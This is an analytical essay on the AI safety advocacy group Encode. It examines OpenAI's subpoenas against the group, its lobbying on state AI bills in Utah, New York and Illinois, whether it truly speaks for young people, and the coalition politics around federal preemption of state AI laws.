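Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a very different account. He wrote that Encode had not "fully disclosed" its funding, and that a safety group's decision to side with Musk raised legitimate questions about whether a competitor was backing it. He called subpoenas routine and said he had been told that someone phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange the delivery. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. One of the company's lawyers, Ann O'Leary, had already accused its critics of avoiding the question of "who is really funding them", according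 to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, sides firmly with Encode but reprints Kwon's reply and all nine of OpenAI's requests, six of which name Musk. It is fair to ask whether Musk funded a group that supported him in court, and Kwon was right that Encode had not disclosed everything. But one of those six requests covers "all Documents and Communications concerning SB 53", not just those about dealings with Musk. Kwon answered that lawyers usually start with "all" and then negotiate. Even so, OpenAI could have asked about Musk without asking for a small opponent's private messages on a bill that would regulate OpenAI.

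Encode objected and handed nothing over. According to Kwon, its lawyer denied having some of the material and refused to answer other requests. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that a magistrate judge had meanwhile blocked OpenAI from seeking more documents about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company. Some OpenAI employees were uneasy too, including Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, who wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

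OpenAI produced little evidence that Musk was behind Encode, and its suspicion had nothing to do with anyone's age. Encode had three full-time employees at the time, and Revanur, who was still in college, wasn't one of them.

Revanur's later conduct raises a different doubt about independence. Encode put out a conciliatory statement accepting that OpenAI could reasonably have worried about collusion. When 80,000 Hours suggested that this looked like appeasement, Revanur replied that Encode would meet the company's lobbyists on every state bill and needed to be able to work with them. She pointed out that OpenAI later backed an Illinois bill requiring outside audits. Staying on working terms with OpenAI is a sensible strategy for a lobbying group, but it gives Encode something to lose by criticizing the company too harshly.

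### Utah's HB 286

In 2026 the charge that Encode served hidden interests came from the right. On January 14, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah. Days later Fiefia introduced HB 286, which would have required AI companies to publish plans for public safety and child protection. Encode then paid for a poll, which found broad support for the bill, and for mass text messages that used the results, according to the Washington Examiner.

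The newspaper also described the political background of Encode's staff. One had worked for Senator Alex Padilla, another for a left-of-center Quaker lobby, and Encode's California policy lead for Scott Wiener. The newspaper also treated pronouns on LinkedIn profiles as a sign of progressive politics, which is weaker evidence.

The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) extended the story to Nebraska and Tennessee. In Nebraska, Encode and another nonprofit, the Secure AI Project, hired lobbyists from the same law firm within days of each other and together spent nearly $50,000 by mid-March. The project's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had worked for seven years at Open Philanthropy, the main grantmaker of the Facebook co-founder and Democratic donor Dustin Moskovitz. Encode thus has close working ties to another AI safety group, but using the same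 lobbyists doesn't prove that the two have the same funders, and the project doesn't disclose its donors.

Adam Billen replied that Encode is nonpartisan. He pointed to its work with Republican Senator Ted Cruz and the Trump administration on the Take It Down Act, a federal law against sexual deepfakes. Most of what the Examiner found is ordinary lobbying. Five days is very little time to write a bill, so Encode and Fiefia had probably been working together before the donation. The articles portray Encode as an experienced political group that pays for polls and supports candidates, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adults are using naive young people.

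*The AI Safety Racket*, published by the partisan right-wing newsletter The Dossier, went further and called HB 286's child-safety framing "mere window dressing". The newsletter alleges that the bill's real purpose was to serve Anthropic and a network of donors around Moskovitz. Its main evidence is that the bill targeted developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and closely followed SB 53.

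The objection to the revenue threshold is fair, because a small company with a manipulative companion app could hurt a child just as badly, and the bill's rules for large developers would not have covered it. But The Dossier's summary of the bill lists protections for child users, so child safety was in the text as well as the advertising. The bill's backers may have wanted both to protect children and to regulate large developers. The supposed benefit to Anthropic is also unclear, since the company would have had to follow the rules while smaller rivals would not. The White House called the bill "unfixable", and it died without a floor vote when the session ended in March.

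The published criticism of Encode is about its funding and its use of children as a subject. Hardly any of it concerns young people as speakers, and it does not address how Encode treated its own young members. The witnesses The Dossier describes were parents of children harmed by chatbots and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who had signed AI 2030.

### Whose views are they?

Dean Ball objected to the SB 1047 campaign because, in his account, Encode was using other people's voices, the reverse of the usual suspicion about youth groups. Astral Codex Ten quotes him as writing that the members of the actors' union whom Encode recruited "did not know much about catastrophic risk from AI", and that some dismissed the possibility but supported the bill anyway. He thought they just disliked AI. He feared that such alliances would turn the AI safety movement, which he regarded as friendly to technology,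 into "another generic left-wing cause".

Ball is probably right about many of the actors. Alexander also thought the union's letter came from people who would back almost any law against AI, though he saw more specific interest in extreme risks in a later open letter. This doesn't mean that Encode exploited the actors. Those who fear that AI will copy their voices have their own reasons to want its makers regulated, and they could see what they were signing. But the support of a hundred actors is good evidence only that a bill has a constituency, not that it would prevent a catastrophe.

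The same distinction applies to Encode's members, so it matters how its leaders came to believe in catastrophic risk. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that friends had tried to persuade her to take it seriously, with little success. ChatGPT, which came out in her first year of college, changed her mind. Using language models every day left her "humbled by how wrong and how dismissive I had been before".

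This is her own account, given years later, and an independent-minded leader would want it to be true. It fits the dates, because Encode's agenda widened in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. Even if her friends had changed her mind, that wouldn't have made her their instrument, because people persuaded by a good argument hold the new view as their own. Being used would require something more, such as donors who wrote her positions or a role in which she could speak but not decide. Her part in the SB 1047 negotiations counts against that, since a group that only supplied young spokespeople for a campaign would have had little to do there.

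Revanur sees a subtler danger in her own career. She told 80,000 Hours that an advocate can become "the master of some message" without ever asking whether she believes it. She had gone into what she called "soldier" mode very young, and took a while to step back and ask whether she was wrong about AI. This can happen without any donor or official, and someone who becomes known for a cause at 15 has had less time than most people to work out what she thinks.

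## Does Encode speak for young people, and why does it now rely on other groups?

Encode's view of whom it speaks for has changed. In May 2024, Revanur and colleagues wrote in AI 2030 that their thousand-member group "represents millions of young people across the globe". In May 2026, Revanur told 80,000 Hours that it is "extremely hard and almost impossible" to say "I am the voice of the people", because views on AI are so diverse and "oftentimes ill-formed". She added that this "wasn't true of the way that we had things set up before" either, which in effect withdrew the 2024 claim, though she didn't mention AI 2030.

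### What the claim needed

The political theorist Michael Saward argued in *The Representative Claim* (2010) that elections are only one source of representation, and that anyone can claim to stand for other people and ask an audience to accept that claim. He separates the people who make the claim from the representative they put forward, and the people it concerns from how the claim portrays them. AI 2030 put Encode forward as the representative, portrayed young people as a single generation with the most to lose, and addressed world leaders. Saward thinks the people spoken for should be the ones to judge the claim, but most of the young people concerned had presumably never heard of Encode.

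Young people did not elect Encode to speak for them, but it did have a thousand members. Even if it spoke for only two million young people, that was one member for every 2,000. Most people join a campaign because they already agree with it, so the members' views reveal little about what other young people think. A random sample of the same size would measure young people's opinions to within about three percentage points.

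A group can also be right about what young people want even if no one chose it to represent them. Surveys can test whether it is, but AI 2030 cites no surveys of young people. Even if the group's views matched young people's, older people might hold the same views, as they seem to have done on SB 1047. The group would then represent public opinion in general and have no special claim to represent the young.

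A proper test of whether Encode speaks for young people would be to ask random samples of young and older adults the same questions. The questions should cover the specific risks and rules that Encode considers most important, because people can support regulation in general without sharing its priorities. Researchers should also ask young people whether they want Encode to speak for them, since they might agree with its positions and still not want it to represent them.

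### A hundred young Canadians

*Gen(Z)AI* (Hayes, Linley-Mota and colleagues, 2026) describes a Canadian youth assembly of 100 people aged 17 to 23, held in four cities over seven months. The organizers, from McGill and Simon Fraser universities, recruited across the country and then chose participants by a lottery designed to reflect Canada's regions, languages and demographics. Participants discussed AI chatbots in Toronto, the reliability of information in Montreal, data privacy in Vancouver, and age assurance (checking how old users are) in Halifax.

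Participants heard from experts online for one day and met in person for two days. In groups of five to seven, they listed their values and concerns and drafted recommendations. The whole forum then revised the recommendations and voted on them, and each needed 90% support to pass. Hayes and colleagues count 17 that passed. In April 2026, participants took their proposals to Ottawa, according to Simon Fraser University's *Canadian youth lobby Ottawa for action on AI safety* (2026).

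This process addresses Revanur's worry about ill-formed views better than a survey could, because it gives participants time and information to develop their views. For the same reason, it shows what some young people think after three days of study, which may differ from what their generation thinks now. Participants willing to spend three days on AI policy are also probably more interested in it than most young people. The forums were small, too. If the organizers split the hundred participants evenly, each forum had 25 people, and 23 votes were enough to pass a recommendation.

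Several of the Canadians' requests closely resemble those in AI 2030: labels on AI-generated content, ways to opt out of AI features, money for AI literacy, and independent audits. This overlap is decent evidence that Encode understood what young people wanted from the AI they use every day.

The assembly provides no such evidence on catastrophic risk, which has become central to Encode's work. The organizers picked the four topics, and Hayes and Linley-Mota write that the dominance of catastrophic risk in AI safety debates has drawn policymakers toward "speculative futures". That view is defensible, but participants had no chance to say whether they shared it. The participants themselves complained that officials tend to consult young people only after making the basic decisions.

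The organizers also put the recommendations online for other Canadians to vote on. *Report on the Online Participation complementing the GEN(Z)AI National Youth Forums* counts 4,364 participants and 15,974 votes. These are some of the results from the chatbot forum:

| Issue or proposal | Reactions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | 412 | 84% called it a top or high priority |
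| Loss of critical thinking | 351 | 94% called it a top or high priority |
| Rules against addictive chatbot design | 283 | 74% agreed |
| User flagging, with reports to an independent body | 243 | 90% agreed |
| Opt-outs from AI built into search and social media | 239 | 94% agreed |

These percentages can't be treated as representative of young Canadians. The organizers advertised on social media, so participants selected themselves. People of any age could take part, and they didn't have to give their age. The wording also favored agreement, since each question presented a harm or a remedy without a counterargument.

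The comments are more useful. On addictive design, some participants wanted better user settings, others wanted compulsory limits on use, and some wanted to ban or severely restrict public access to AI. AI 2030 claimed to be "guided by a deep optimism" about AI, so it doesn't represent a 19-year-old who wants to ban chatbots. These comments fit Revanur's later view, that opinion is too varied for one voice, much better than her earlier claim.

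### Why Encode moved on from student volunteers

Revanur's practical reason for the change was that unpaid high school and college students rarely produced "genuine political outcomes". Encode could get them to phone a member of Congress or mobilize in a particular state, but she decided the results didn't justify the effort.

Revanur pointed out that some technology lobbyists have spent 10 or 15 years building relationships with legislators, while a student who lobbies at 17 may have left the state at 18. Encode now also works on how California and New York carry out their new laws, including whether the offices responsible have enough experts and money. That work is slow and better suited to people with full-time policy jobs. Political spending on AI policy has grown too. According to a Politico article that Encode reposted, a single Democratic primary in Manhattan in 2026 attracted $8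 million from an AI industry group and more than $18 million from groups that favor strict AI rules.

As a matter of principle, she also didn't want to "play up support that might not actually be there". Encode now goes to groups that already have firm views and lets them speak for themselves. Her main example was mothers whose children died after using AI companions, which are chatbots that act as friends or partners. A mother who describes what happened to her child has authority because she knows things that a legislator doesn't. She doesn't need to represent anyone or show that many people agree with her.

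Encode still chooses whom to bring together, and it has little reason to invite a teenager whose chatbot helped him through a bad year. The coalition is therefore no more representative of the public than the student movement was. Its advantage is that its members can speak from their own experience without claiming to represent the public.

Revanur raises the same concern when she warns about advocates who never ask whether they believe their own message. She thinks that persuasion and careful analysis are opposite habits and that getting good at one "tends to erode the other", so she advises advocates to question themselves and to spend time with people who will disagree without an agenda. The claim to represent millions sounds impressive in a manifesto, but it needed this check, because a skeptical friend could have quickly refuted it.

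Qureshi, who interviewed Revanur for 80,000 Hours, describes Encode's growth from a grassroots youth organization into the leader of "an unlikely coalition of AI-exposed groups". Qureshi raised a good objection: with the public so angry about AI, a grassroots movement might now achieve more than an insider group. Revanur answered that such networks are very hard to build and that the public doesn't hold one view. This explains why a small nonprofit would choose coalitions, but it doesn't show that they work better than a well-funded volunteer network, which Encode never had. Public concern about AI was rising as Encode changed its approach, so its later victories don't show which approach works better.

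### New York and Illinois

Two of those victories were laws modeled on SB 53. Encode campaigned for New York's RAISE Act, which came from Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes and was signed in late 2025. Accounts disagree about whether the final text requires an audit. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that the act requires one independent audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the audit requirement was dropped during negotiations that industry heavily influenced.

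Illinois went further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, which requires an independent audit every year. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger. The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, opposed it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

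Revanur cited Illinois in response to the worry that SB 53 had set a low standard for everyone else by dropping audits. She argued that legislators find it easier to act once they have seen another governor get credit for a similar law. The timing supports her argument, since Illinois legislators passed an audit requirement about eight months after Newsom signed SB 53 without one.

The Illinois audits check only whether a company has followed its own safety plan. Scott Wisor, the Secure AI policy director who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its plan and still release something risky. He wants outside evaluators to judge the models themselves.

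Awkwardly for opponents of preemption, the Illinois law also bars local governments from regulating AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Encode's Sunny Gandhi nonetheless called it "the strongest AI safety law in the country". His praise isn't necessarily inconsistent with opposing federal preemption. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that opponents of preemption won't negotiate unless Congress offers something stronger than the states already have, so she judges preemption by whether the higher level of government has the better rules.

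### Can the coalition stay together?

Congress has repeatedly considered preemption, which would block or override state AI laws. Jones (2026) recounts in *Statement*, for the Future of Life Institute, that the Senate rejected it 99 to 1 in the summer of 2025 and that an attempt to add it to a defense bill failed that November. President Trump then signed an executive order in December that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress still had not passed a preemption law by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

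Revanur gives much of the credit to a coalition of conservatives worried about families, bereaved mothers, Nashville singers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers. Encode's Adam Billen holds monthly calls to coordinate hundreds of allies, and Encode shares the organizing with groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation. It is hard to say how much difference this made, since the 99-to-1 vote suggests that preemption had problems in the Senate that no single coalition could have created.

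Qureshi asked whether working with such different groups would dilute Encode's aims, leaving it to pursue only what everyone could accept. Revanur called this a "fair concern". She replied that people with different goals can unite against a common enemy more easily than behind a common proposal, and that Encode has limits on what it will support. She also stressed trust, saying that allies who object to a line in a bill will get on a call, hear Encode's explanation and often change their minds.

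Revanur's point about a common enemy is convincing as long as the aim is to block a bill. Relying on trust has drawbacks as well as benefits. If a mother accepts a clause on audits because she trusts Encode, her support is evidence of Encode's reputation but says little about whether the clause is good. Revanur doesn't want to put words in anyone's mouth, so she should want her allies to understand the details they endorse.

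A bill now in Congress could test the coalition. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave state protections for minors in place.

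Those three subjects are the core of the Illinois law, so Encode would lose the chance to win similar rules in a fourth state. But a parents' group could keep most of what it cares about. In May, Revanur said supporters of preemption had offered nothing that would get any key ally to "peel" away, but a bill like this might do so.

On November 19 Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. That would remove much of the temptation to split, though someone would have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

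### The youth argument in 2026

Before Trahan signed on to the bill, six groups, including Encode, had backed a petition urging her not to support preemption. More than 3,800 Massachusetts voters signed it. In the release on Encode's press page, Kaitlynn Cherry of Design It For Us makes the case for listening to young people. She writes "as a young person based in Massachusetts" and asks Trahan to listen to others like her. Billen, speaking for Encode, cites "overwhelming support" for stronger rules and the safety of "children, families, and workers", though two years earlier Encode would probably have made Cherry's argument itself.

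The "millions" Encode refers to have also changed. In a 2025 statement from Encode, Billen warned that overriding state laws would leave "millions of Americans vulnerable" to deepfake pornography and fraud. The statement mentions children, patients, and older people targeted by scammers. Encode describes them as people the laws protect but doesn't claim to speak for them.

Revanur still speaks as a young person when programs invite her to. In February 2026 she appeared with Ava Smithing, advocacy director at the Young People's Alliance, on a podcast episode about what older generations get wrong about AI. The notes for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Future According to Gen Z* (2026) call Encode "youth-led" and describe a generation that uses AI enthusiastically but worries "most of all" about having no say in the future. They cite no survey for that ranking. In her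 interview with 80,000 Hours three months later, Revanur's age came up mostly in the story of how Encode began, and she didn't argue that young people deserve a say because they will inherit AI.

Encode can still fairly be called "youth-led", since Revanur was 22 at the time of the podcast. The label describes who runs Encode, which makes it much easier to defend than a claim about whom Encode represents. It won't stay true for long under the same leaders, because Gandhi and Billen are already 24 or 25.
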